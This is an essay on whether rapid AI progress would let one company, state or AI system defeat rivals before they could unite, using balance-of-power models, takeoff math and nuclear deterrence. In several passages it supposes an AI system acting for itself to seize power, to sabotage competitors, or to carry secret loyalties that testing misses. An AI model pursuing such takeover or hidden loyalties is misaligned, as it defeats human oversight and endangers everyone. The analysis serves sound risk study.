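# Would fast AI progress leave rivals time to unite against the leader?

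## How the fear of being next holds back a conqueror

Balance-of-power politics starts from the fact that a state can be stronger than each of its rivals but weaker than all of them together. Such a state cannot beat them all at once, but it may be able to beat them one after another, which is called sequential defeat. The main obstacle is that the remaining rivals may be next, so they have a reason to help the current victim. Historians and political scientists have mostly studied this problem among kings, cities and states. It now also arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where the strong party could be a company with the most capable systems, a state that controls them, or an AI system acting for itself.

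Suppose a strong party attacks one rival and the others stay out of it. At some point the others realize that they are next, but it may be too late for them to do anything about it. The worry with AI is that the strong party's power could grow so fast that the others have no time to act, even if they fully understand their position.

In 428 BC the city of Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens, which had turned an alliance against Persia into an empire. In Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*, the city's envoys explain to the Spartans how Athens did it. They say Athens led its stronger allies against the weaker ones first and left the strong for last, when they were "stripped of their natural allies". Had Athens started with Mytilene, the envoys argued, the other cities would still have had their own forces and somebody to rally around. The envoys had seen what happened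 to the other cities and expected the same for their own, since Athens was unlikely to subdue everyone else and then spare Mytilene. They were asking for an army and had good reason to make Athens look methodical, but their account is still a clear description of sequential defeat.

### What a threatened rival can do

Schweller wrote in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that whether states ally more often with the weaker or the stronger side in a conflict is critical to grand strategy. Most of the vocabulary comes from attempts to answer this question.

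Balancing means siding with the weak against the strong. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, distinguishes internal balancing, where a state builds up its own forces, from external balancing, where it looks for allies. A balancing coalition is an alliance of weaker parties that want to stop the strongest from dominating them all. Balancing is easy to put off because, as Savic and Shirkey stress in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a state accepts a definite loss now to avoid a larger but uncertain one later.

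Siding with the strong is bandwagoning. A state may do it for protection, or for a share of what the strong party wins.

Buck-passing means leaving others to resist the strongest party. According to Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, a state may do this simply to avoid the burden, or because it expects to come out ahead while the others wear each other down. If enough states reason this way, no coalition forms in time and the aggressor can defeat its opponents one at a time. Their main example is Europe before 1939, when governments wrongly believed that defenders had the advantage and that an ally left alone for a while would hold out, so they saw no hurry to help. Savic and Shirkey doubt that buck-passing explains most failures to balance. In their models, states are more likely to postpone balancing than to leave it to others.

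A rising power can also offer other states gains or promises in return for staying out of a fight, which is called bought neutrality. Savic and Shirkey note that aggressors often seek such deals to isolate their opponents. But nothing binds the rising power to keep its promises once it is stronger, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Savic and Shirkey even argue that this problem lies behind all balancing, because if a rising state could bind itself never to use its new strength against the others, they would take the deal rather than spend money on balancing. Mytilene had roughly this kind of arrangement with Athens, which let it keep its fleet and formal independence while subduing other allies. Mytilene's envoys did not expect the arrangement to last.

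A threatened rival can, finally, strike first. A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

### Three parties with powers 3, 4 and 5

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) analyzes how the fear of being removed next affects a small group that shares power, such as a military junta, when its members cannot make binding promises. For example, a group might have three members with powers 3, 4 and 5. Any side with more than half of the remaining members' total power can always remove the rest, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power.

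Suppose three parties have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and removing a rival takes more than half of the total. No party has more than 6 of the 12 units alone, but any two do together. If the weakest party joins the middle party to remove the leader, its share of the spoils rises from 25 percent (3/12) to 43 percent (3/7). But the middle party then holds 4 of the remaining 7 units, so it removes its partner and keeps everything. The weakest party can foresee this and refuses to join. The weakest and middle parties also refuse to join the leader, because the leader would outweigh either of them once the third party was gone. In every possible pair the weaker member would be removed next, so no pair forms and all three survive.

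The same fear protects the leader, though. The two weaker parties could together remove the one that most threatens them, but they don't because the weakest does not trust the middle one. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example with four members whose powers are 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three smaller members have a combined power of 21, just enough to remove the largest. But the member with 11 would then outweigh the other two combined and would remove them too, so the three never act against the largest.

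The 3-4-5 example also counts anyone who stays out of a fight as an opponent of the attacker, because the attacker needs a majority of all the power in the game. The leader therefore cannot defeat the weakest party while the middle one stays out, even though 5 is more than 3 and would afterwards be more than 4. This matters a good deal for conquest, because others have often stayed out of real conquerors' fights.

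People do not reliably think this far ahead. Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, had 132 students play a version of the game for money, with powers of 20, 35 and 45 and usually a pot of $5. In theory all three players should survive every time, but they did so in only about 30 percent of the early games and 40 percent of the later ones. Only about half of the players in the weakest position turned down a two-party alliance that left them open to removal in the next round. Practice helped, and higher stakes probably did too. When the last game was for $50, all three survived more than 60 percent of the time, though there were few such games. Governments deciding whether to help a neighbor have more at stake than the students did, but they cannot practice a dozen times first.

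### When the outcome of a fight is uncertain

In the example so far the bigger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn drop that assumption. In their model an attacking side with total power *a* beats a defending side with total power *d* with probability

aᵅ / (aᵅ + dᵅ)

where α sets how much size counts. At α = 1 the chance of winning is proportional to power. As α rises the larger side wins more and more surely, and for very large α the formula comes close to the certain victories of the earlier model. Losers drop out of the game and survivors keep the power they had. A party can also attack alone, and then the third party may join either side or wait.

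The figures below come from this formula with powers of 3, 4 and 5 and α = 2. In peace, each party receives a share of the spoils equal to its share of power. Once fighting starts, it continues until one party is left, because with α above 1 the stronger of two survivors always gains by attacking. The other rows therefore show each party's chance of ending up with everything.

| What happens | Weakest (3) | Middle (4) | Leader (5) |
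|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 25.0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Leader and middle party attack the weakest | 10.0% | 35.1% | 54.9% |
| Leader attacks the weakest, middle party stays out | 9.5% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Leader attacks the weakest, middle party defends it | 23.8% | 42.4% | 33.8% |

The peace no longer holds, even though everyone in this example understands the situation. The middle party knows that the leader will turn on it once the weakest is gone. It would still help the leader remove the weakest, because it values a 35 percent chance of everything slightly more than a safe third. It does even better by standing aside. If the leader attacks alone, waiting gives the middle party a 46 percent chance of finishing on top, against 42 percent if it defends the victim, because waiting spares it one of the two fights. The leader can count on the middle party to stand aside, so attacking is worthwhile.

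Polborn and Polborn see the end of the Second Roman Triumvirate in much these terms. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three rulers, in 36 BC. Mark Antony did not intervene, and Octavian later defeated Antony too. Their other example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev to keep Trotsky from the succession. He then broke with those two and expelled them with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky did not intervene. Stalin expelled Trotsky soon after, then turned on the three who had helped him.

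Uncertainty can also work against the leader. At α = 4, the middle party gains by starting a war against the leader, and the weakest party then joins in. The weakest party would have preferred peace, which was worth 25 percent to it. Joining gives it only 19 percent, but once the war has begun, staying out gives it 15 percent, because it would most likely then face the leader alone. In most of the cases that Polborn and Polborn examine, at least one party has a reason to break the peace.

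These results assume that the parties care only about their expected winnings. A government that would rather keep a safe third than gamble for the whole is harder to tempt into war, so such caution should make peace more stable. The effect of high war costs is less clear. Polborn and Polborn construct a case in which these costs would keep the last two survivors from fighting each other, so the middle party feels safe enough to let the leader destroy the weakest.

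The model also leaves out the land, money and soldiers that most conquerors count on gaining from victory. If the winner of each fight absorbs the loser's power and α = 2, the middle party's chance from standing aside drops from 46 percent to 20, because it will then face an opponent with a power of 8. Defending the victim still gives it a 42 percent chance, so it defends, and the leader no longer benefits from attacking alone. Bystanders have a much stronger reason to step in when they can see a conqueror absorbing its victims' power. The conqueror can get around this by sharing the loot. If the middle party joins the attack and receives a proportionate share, its chance is again 35 percent, slightly better than under peace.

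### Growth and the time available

The powers discussed so far do not grow stronger over time, but the argument about AI is about growth, and it has its own terms. A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead, in calendar time or capability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop that might produce a fast takeoff, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and the improved AI speeds up that research further. A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough to dominate all rivals, even if they combine. Much of the discussion of who might combine concerns the middle powers, which are states with real economic or military weight that trail the United States and China in AI.

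In the example with powers of 3, 4 and 5, if only the leader grows, it passes the other two's combined power of 7 after log₂(7/5), or 0.49, doublings. That takes about 2.4 years if its power doubles every five years, and about three months if it doubles every six months. In the version where the bigger side always wins, the leader then gains a decisive strategic advantage. The same threshold, half of the total power, also matters when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. Polborn and Polborn prove that, for α above 1, a leader with less than half of the total power never wants to fight both of the others at once, while a leader with more than half prefers attacking them both to peace.

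The result depends on how fast the rivals grow. If they double every year while the leader doubles every six months, they have about six months instead of three, and if they match its growth, it never overtakes their combined power. They have less time if they cannot use their full combined strength, as allies seldom can. If these two can use only 80 percent of it, the leader needs to reach just 5.6, which takes about ten months at the slower rate of growth and one month at the faster. These calculations treat power as a single quantity, but an AI developer whose models become twice as capable may not become twice as hard to stop. How capability translates into power is a large part of the dispute.

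Waiting lowers a weak party's chance of winning, even if it has good reasons to distrust its allies. With α = 2, the weakest party has a 24 percent chance of finishing on top if it joins the middle party against the leader immediately. If the two wait until the leader has doubled to 10, its chance falls to 12 percent.

A coalition comes in time only if rivals can recognize the danger, agree to act together, and bring force or pressure to bear before the leader becomes too strong for the remaining rivals to stop, even together. Their response time is the total time these three steps take. Savic and Shirkey find that doubt about how strong a rising state is hampers recognition more than doubt about what it intends does.

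Any of these steps can take up all the available time. Mytilene recognized its danger years before it revolted and approached Sparta during peacetime, but Sparta turned it away. Sparta agreed to help only after the revolt had begun. According to Thucydides, the Spartans then called up their allies for an invasion by land and sea, but the allies were slow to assemble because they were busy with the harvest and tired of campaigning. A fleet eventually sailed for Lesbos, but Mytilene surrendered before it arrived.

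Devereaux, a military historian, argues in his essay series *Collections* that most states gain by opposing the leader as long as balancing can work, but that once it cannot, each gains by supporting the leader, in the hope of surviving as a client with some freedom left. His example is Rome, which beat one large coalition in Italy and then another that had brought in the Greek king Pyrrhus, after which nobody in Italy disputed its position. In modern Europe, by contrast, coalitions brought down the Habsburgs, Bourbon and Napoleonic France, and Germany twice, according to McCallion. If Devereaux is right, rivals who merely expect to be too late have a reason to change sides early, and that expectation could break up a coalition.

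When a conqueror attacks several rivals in turn, the time they have to unite depends on the interval between one victim's defeat and the attack on the next (or the next one's defeat, where historians cannot date a separate attack). Each defeat warns the remaining rivals but also removes a possible ally. With only three parties, the warning is useless, because once the weakest has fallen, the middle party has 4 units of power against the leader's 5. With more rivals, some can fall before the rest must unite. If a leader with 10 units faces six rivals with 3 each, the rivals have 18 together, then 15 after one defeat, 12 after two and 9 after three, so they can lose two and still win if they unite before the third falls. If the leader absorbs each victim's power, it has 13 against 15 after the first defeat and 16 against 12 after the second, so the rivals can lose only one and still win.

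The leader's growth between conquests further shortens the time its rivals have to unite. Suppose one of the six has just fallen and the leader absorbs nothing from it but keeps growing. The other five have 15 between them and the leader has 10, so it needs 0.58 doublings to overtake them. If it doubles every five years, they have almost three years to recognize the threat, agree to unite and deploy their forces, but if it doubles every six months, they have three and a half months.

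## The case that fast AI progress closes the window

In the examples so far, the leader doubled its power at a steady rate. People who think that fast AI progress would leave rivals too little time to unite usually expect that rate to rise, because AI would take over the research that improves AI. A small lead could then become overwhelming within months, even if rivals stay the same number of months behind.

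### How takeoff speed widens a lead

Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. His answer depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the usual lag between rival projects. He estimated that lag from six technologies that the superpowers raced to build in the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The runner-up trailed by roughly 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 and 60 months, from shortest lag to longest. If takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way.

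A follower can lose even if it enters takeoff before the leader has finished. Bostrom imagines a project that has a six-month lead and needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). After nine months the leader reaches what he calls the crossover, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The leader has superintelligence three months later, in month twelve, while the follower does not reach the crossover until month fifteen. Bostrom compares the projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first is over the top and speeding down the other side.

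He also gives a simple formula for such a takeoff. In his example, outside researchers double an AI's capability every 18 months until the crossover. After that the AI's own work counts too, and its capability *I* grows at the rate

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

where *c* is the constant effort from outside, and *I* equals *c* at the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18.

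The figures below apply this formula to a leader and to a follower that goes through the same steps six months later. Capability at the crossover is set to 1.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 25.5 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

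The follower is six months behind in every row. If both had kept doubling their capability every 18 months, the leader would have stayed 1.3 times as capable as the follower. With the feedback loop, the leader overtakes two such followers combined about ten months after its crossover, and five of them after about sixteen. More rivals delay this point, but each additional one adds less time than the last.

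The formula favors the leader, because it assumes that improving the AI gets easier as the AI gets better. It also gives infinite capability at month 18, so it must fail before then. Bostrom offers it only as an illustration and says many other paths are possible.

Followers can also copy the leader, which the table leaves out. Bostrom agrees that imitation usually helps those behind, but he doubts that the benefit keeps growing as the gap widens. A project that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's ideas even if it learns of them, much as a cyclist who drops too far back gets no shelter from the riders in front. A leader that is far enough ahead might also stop its own leaks or sabotage its competitors. If the leader is itself an AI system, it has no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

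### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

Many people who doubt Bostrom's picture expect AI to improve more gradually and in many places at once, with weaker projects combining against any that gets ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could break away even under gradual, widespread progress. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that, under those conditions, a single project could take over the world if it chose to.

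Kokotajlo began with military history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He asked readers to imagine all of Germany in 1939 traveling back to 1910, and pointed out that ironclad steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He estimated that the later power would have had about a 90 percent chance of winning. These are guesses, and he said he was not a historian.

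If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough if progress becomes ten times faster, and a lead of less than four months if it becomes a hundred times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everybody's public discoveries as well as the ones it keeps to itself. The project with the most private discoveries therefore has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. It also discovers slightly faster than any of them, so its advantage grows.

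Rivals would try to get that private stock, but Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and successful spying to speed up 10 or 100 times along with research, because both depend on people, companies and governments, which would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. A leader also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since AI companies had already gone for years without making a profit. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project.

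In the scenario he considered realistic, the leader starts out a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months midway through takeoff. Six months would then equal 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress at the speeds he assumed. (He wrote 15 to 150, which does not fit his multiplier.) That lead would equal the 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

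Kokotajlo also considered whether the others might unite and shut the leader out of their own research. He thought this would be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project, so one project would still come out on top. These are weak objections to a balancing coalition, whose members could impose sanctions or threaten war without sharing any research. If the coalition became stronger than the leader, its members would have achieved their goal.

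### Why a lead can grow and shrink at once

A few months later, he decided that a key part of the argument was wrong. He had confused a lead measured in ideas that nobody else has with a lead measured in calendar time. A company with 100 such ideas is a year ahead of competitors that discover 100 a year. If the competitors become ten times faster and the company still has only 100 ideas to itself, they can catch up in about five weeks.

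He illustrated this with two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Projects likewise stay a fixed time apart if they all keep all their ideas to themselves, and the table above is based on the same constant lag.

In reality, a project learns a lot from others. If the leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, most of its acceleration comes from a source that speeds up its rivals too. Its lead in capability then grows only slightly, while the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current level shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout takeoff would be almost as hard for such a project as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been during the twentieth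 century.

He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during takeoff, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. But he no longer believed that a leader could easily keep such a lead while everybody sped up. He made an exception for a leader responsible for much of the progress itself, and thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably qualify. The 30 percent figure is based on judgment rather than calculation.

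It is also unclear whether a lead in time or a lead in capability matters more in a fight. The lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. But if the two fight today, the outcome depends on what each can do today, which is closer to the lead in capability. A leader could therefore become more dangerous while its lead in months shrinks, provided it keeps enough of its discoveries private.

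### A few months' lead against governments at human speed

Newer versions of the argument require a lead of only months, not years. Ajeya Cotra, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, she argues, the same calendar gap "translates into a much larger gap in capability level". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that even a tenfold speedup would produce a decade of AI development in a year. A company six months ahead would then have a lead equal to five years of progress at the earlier pace.

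Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he adds that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

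The other half of the argument is that governments would not speed up to match. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI progress to outpace normal policymaking in an intelligence explosion. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that existing checks on power, including those between states, "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

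Fast AI progress could leave rivals too little time to recognize the danger, agree on a response and put it in place. They may not recognize the danger because companies use their newest systems internally first. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress inside the laboratories could accelerate faster than outsiders can observe. Rivals that do recognize the danger still have to agree on what to do, and Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. If research runs at ten times its earlier speed and a coalition takes two years to form, the leader makes as much progress in those two years as it would have made in twenty at the earlier speed.

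Using force also takes time, because much of the work is physical. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus then spreads by itself, whereas people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and administer it person by person. An alliance that has to build weapons or move troops would face similar delays.

The gap in speed may be smaller than this suggests. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments bring AI into their own policy work and write emergency plans in advance, which would help them respond faster. They also think attack and defense could both move at AI speed in mostly digital areas such as cybersecurity.

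A more basic difficulty is that the leader's institutions are slow too. If the leader is a state, its cabinet has to decide on war, its factories have to produce the weapons, and its officers have to learn to use them. The leader is faster than its rivals only where it can act without waiting for any of this, as it perhaps could in a cyberattack. If the leader is an AI system acting for itself, it doesn't need a cabinet's approval, but it still needs some way to act in the physical world.

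### Time to attack and time to defend

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, have a simple model of whether the first superintelligence would eliminate its competitors. They call the question of how many superintelligences will shape the future the polarity problem. In the model, one AI system finishes takeoff first and prepares an attack that would permanently disable a second system. The second finishes takeoff later and immediately prepares a defense. Takeoff takes equally long for both, so its length cancels out, and the attacker wins if

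attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defense takes 50, and the defender is 51 days behind. The attack is ready on day 100 and the defense on day 101, so the defender loses. Now suppose both systems have fewer resources and take 50% longer, so the attack takes 150 days and the defense 75. The defender is still 51 days behind, so the defense is ready on day 126, in time to stop the attack.

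Slowing both sides equally saved the defender because the lag mattered less. Speeding both up has the opposite effect. If attack and defense each take a tenth of the original time but the lag stays the same, the attack is ready on day 10 and the defense on day 56. This may be the clearest form of the view that fast progress closes the window. A defender can survive a lag of several weeks when an attack takes years to prepare, but not when it takes days.

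The model has only one round, but it is easy to extend to a leader that attacks several rivals in turn, all equally far behind, and needs the full attack time for each. With the original numbers, the first rival falls on day 100, but the second attack is not ready until day 200, by which time the second rival has had its defense for 99 days. In another of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, however, the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defense takes 3. Each rival needs until day 63 to defend itself, but the leader can defeat one every six days, or ten by day 60. Rivals would have to prepare together before the leader finished takeoff, because the first defeat would come too late to serve as a warning.

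Choosing the more realistic set of numbers is a matter of judgment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that in cybersecurity, the field that shaped the model, attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Each side then finds only a few weaknesses, so the defender is unlikely to have fixed the one the attacker uses. Heavy investment may favor the defender, who can eventually find most weaknesses.

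They also expect a single winner to be less likely when there are more AI systems. An attacker has to divide its resources among more targets, and if it fails, more of the others may sanction it. A system that is not sure it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself first, since another system may already be preparing an attack.

The model assumes that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, and that nobody can negotiate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves point out the most serious limit for this question. They do not think the model suits a conflict between AI and humans, which would probably look more like a conventional war. Most of the rivals that might form a coalition against a leading AI power are states, with territory, armies and in some cases nuclear weapons. An attacker could conceivably break into a computer system in six days, but that is a very short time to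 defeat a country.

### From better AI to a defeated rival

Attack time covers everything a leader must do to defeat a rival with its better AI. This is the least developed part of the case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several basic questions about it as open, including which weapons would be decisive, how intelligent the AI would have to be, and whether persuasion could defeat a rival without violence.

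*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets two demanding conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leader's military capability would have to grow extremely fast, because rivals would probably try to impede its development of superintelligence if its strength grew gradually. The leader would also have to undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation, because a state that can still destroy the leader's cities is not defeated, even if its AI is far behind.

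*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any single step in AI capability would give a decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. Military strength might continue to depend mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and new supply chains for specialized materials take time. If so, the ratios in the table above would overstate the leader's military advantage, perhaps by a lot.

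The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted 49 months, is the closest historical test. The United States did not use it to defeat the Soviet Union. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the United States could have won automatically by attacking, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted, but chose not to.

An attack might not have worked. In 2014, members of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book argued about this. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. (Christiano, who also took part, agreed that a very fast and surprising jump in AI could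 be decisive.) If the second member was right, a lead of several years in the most powerful weapon ever built was not immediately enough to defeat the main rival. If the first was right, the rival survived only because the leader held back, which an AI system acting for itself might not do.

Aschenbrenner argues, in a passage also quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that superintelligence would provide a decisive advantage even against nuclear deterrents. If so, rivals could not count on their arsenals to give them time. But this claim is disputed, and a leader would need great confidence in it before attacking a nuclear power, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several of the leader's cities.

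The leader also might not have to fight a war. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few people at the head of a leading project could use millions of superintelligent systems to seize power in their own country. The AI in the country's military could have secret loyalties that testing fails to detect. Cotra thinks the police and armed forces might come to depend entirely on one company's AI, because nothing else could protect them against AI of that strength. Kokotajlo came to imagine a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than open conflict.

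Capturing a government removes much of the difficulty, because the group gets an existing army instead of having to build one. It would also give other states little to react to beforehand, since no army crosses a border. But a coup gives the group control of only one country. It would still face the other nuclear powers, which would have time to respond while the group worked to turn its new position against them.

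## The case that rivals would have time

Many people doubt that a leading AI power could defeat all its rivals before they responded. AI companies learn and buy a great deal from each other, which makes it hard for one to get far ahead. A small lead might not be enough to defeat anyone. The leader would also have to turn better AI into working weapons and overcome nuclear deterrents. Meanwhile, its rivals would have their own AI to help them see the danger and organize against the leader.

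### Why keeping technology secret is expensive

The leading project Kokotajlo describes gets ahead by using everybody's public discoveries while hiding its own. Christiano replied that companies also pay to use each other's private technology. A project that refuses to sell its technology earns less, so it can buy less technology from others and less of the computing power, energy and data that Christiano thought drove most progress in AI. Projects that traded would therefore improve much faster.

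Kokotajlo was counting on investors to support a secretive project for a few years. But he also assumed that AI was making the economy grow extremely fast, and in such an economy, investors who were rich a year ago would soon have little money compared with the companies that sell AI. Suppose a secretive project has a fixed budget twice as large as a competitor's, and the competitor's budget grows with its revenue, doubling every six months. The budgets are equal after six months, and after two years the competitor can spend eight times as much. Kokotajlo accepted that the secretive project's lead would shrink as it became relatively poorer.

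But a company can sometimes sell its technology and still keep it secret. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that Google charges for access to its search technology without showing anyone how it works. AI companies sell access to their models in much the same way. Kokotajlo also suggested that a government could tax the whole economy and spend the money on a secret project. The project's budget would then grow with the economy without the project having to sell anything.

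Christiano also thought that a company able to outpace the rest of the world would already make up a large part of the world economy. If winning depended on computing power, the world would spend heavily on it, so a company with more computing power than everyone else combined would account for a large share of all spending. Another participant noted that a project spending $1 billion a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match the rest, while a project spending $100 billion would have to double about ten times. Rivals would have a decade to react to the larger project if it doubled every year, but ten months if it doubled every month.

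Kokotajlo objected that income is a poor guide to who can conquer whom. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, and he ruled it three years later. But Cortés could start small because tens of thousands of local people who might have helped stop him wanted to be rid of the Aztecs and joined him instead.

Christiano did not make the same claim about states. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily". He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. This is a large concession, because the need to trade makes it hard for a company to outgrow the world on its own but gives rivals much less protection against a state, or against a company that has taken control of one.

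Trade also depends on companies and governments being willing to share. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models, but they thought both would be unlikely in a real race. Followers could therefore lose access to the leader's technology when they most needed it to keep up.

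### How far behind is too far

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a single step in AI capability would be decisive. In their example, a leader at capability level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15, but perhaps not a rival at level 29.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of personal notes, guesses that Christiano reasons similarly. On this reading, the runners-up could fight back fairly well with AI that is almost as capable, and they would soon reach the leader's current level, though the leader would have advanced further by then. The page also supposes that even he would expect a single winner if an AI on the verge of takeoff suddenly appeared in today's world, where nothing comparable could oppose it. If so, he disagrees with Bostrom mostly about how close the followers would be.

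The same delay puts a rival more levels behind when progress is faster. A rival six months behind trails by one level if a new level arrives every six months, but by fifteen if one arrives every twelve days. So the argument is strong for slow progress and weak for an intelligence explosion, unless followers can shorten their lag in calendar time as progress speeds up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why rivals might have time to unite against the leader. Adding computing power and data seems to bring diminishing returns, so the leader pays more for its next improvement than a follower pays for the same improvement later. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, a technique called distillation.

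Rivals can also steal the leader's model. On a common five-level security scale, only the highest level withstands a determined operation by a well-resourced state, and most observers put AI companies at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a company could fix this within a few months. But a thief needs enough computing power to run the stolen model and the knowledge to use and improve it. If a new level of capability arrives every twelve days, a stolen model is soon out of date, so the thief would have to keep stealing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of this conclusive, since AI might also improve the leader's security, and better algorithms might not run into the same diminishing returns.

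They also discuss the objection that an intelligence explosion could take the leader through many levels before anyone caught up. They reply that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage it raced for. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it does not help the rivals, because the strong party would then be an AI system acting for itself, and they would have just as little time to unite against it.

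Gradual progress today does not rule out rapid progress later. *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a future in which AI improves gradually until it is almost as capable as people and then improves very rapidly. Rivals would have years of warning and might start the rapid phase close behind the leader, but they would have little time once it began. The warning would help them only if they used those years to prepare.

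### Factories, armies and nuclear weapons

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that turning better AI into military power is much harder than most discussions of AI assume. In his example, an AI works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, but people still have to build the factories and make a thousand small decisions about production, and the armed forces have to make thousands more before they can use the drones. These people want different things and have information that others lack, and a more intelligent adviser cannot simply remove those conflicts.

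A reader of Kokotajlo's original argument raised a similar objection to his claim that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. The reader argued that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have taken western Europe before that happened. The reader also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, where the United States had roughly the technological lead that Kokotajlo thought decisive but still failed politically. However, the invasion drove the Taliban from power in about two months, and a leader that only wants to remove its rivals one by one may not care whether it can govern them afterwards.

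Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle. Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a country fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

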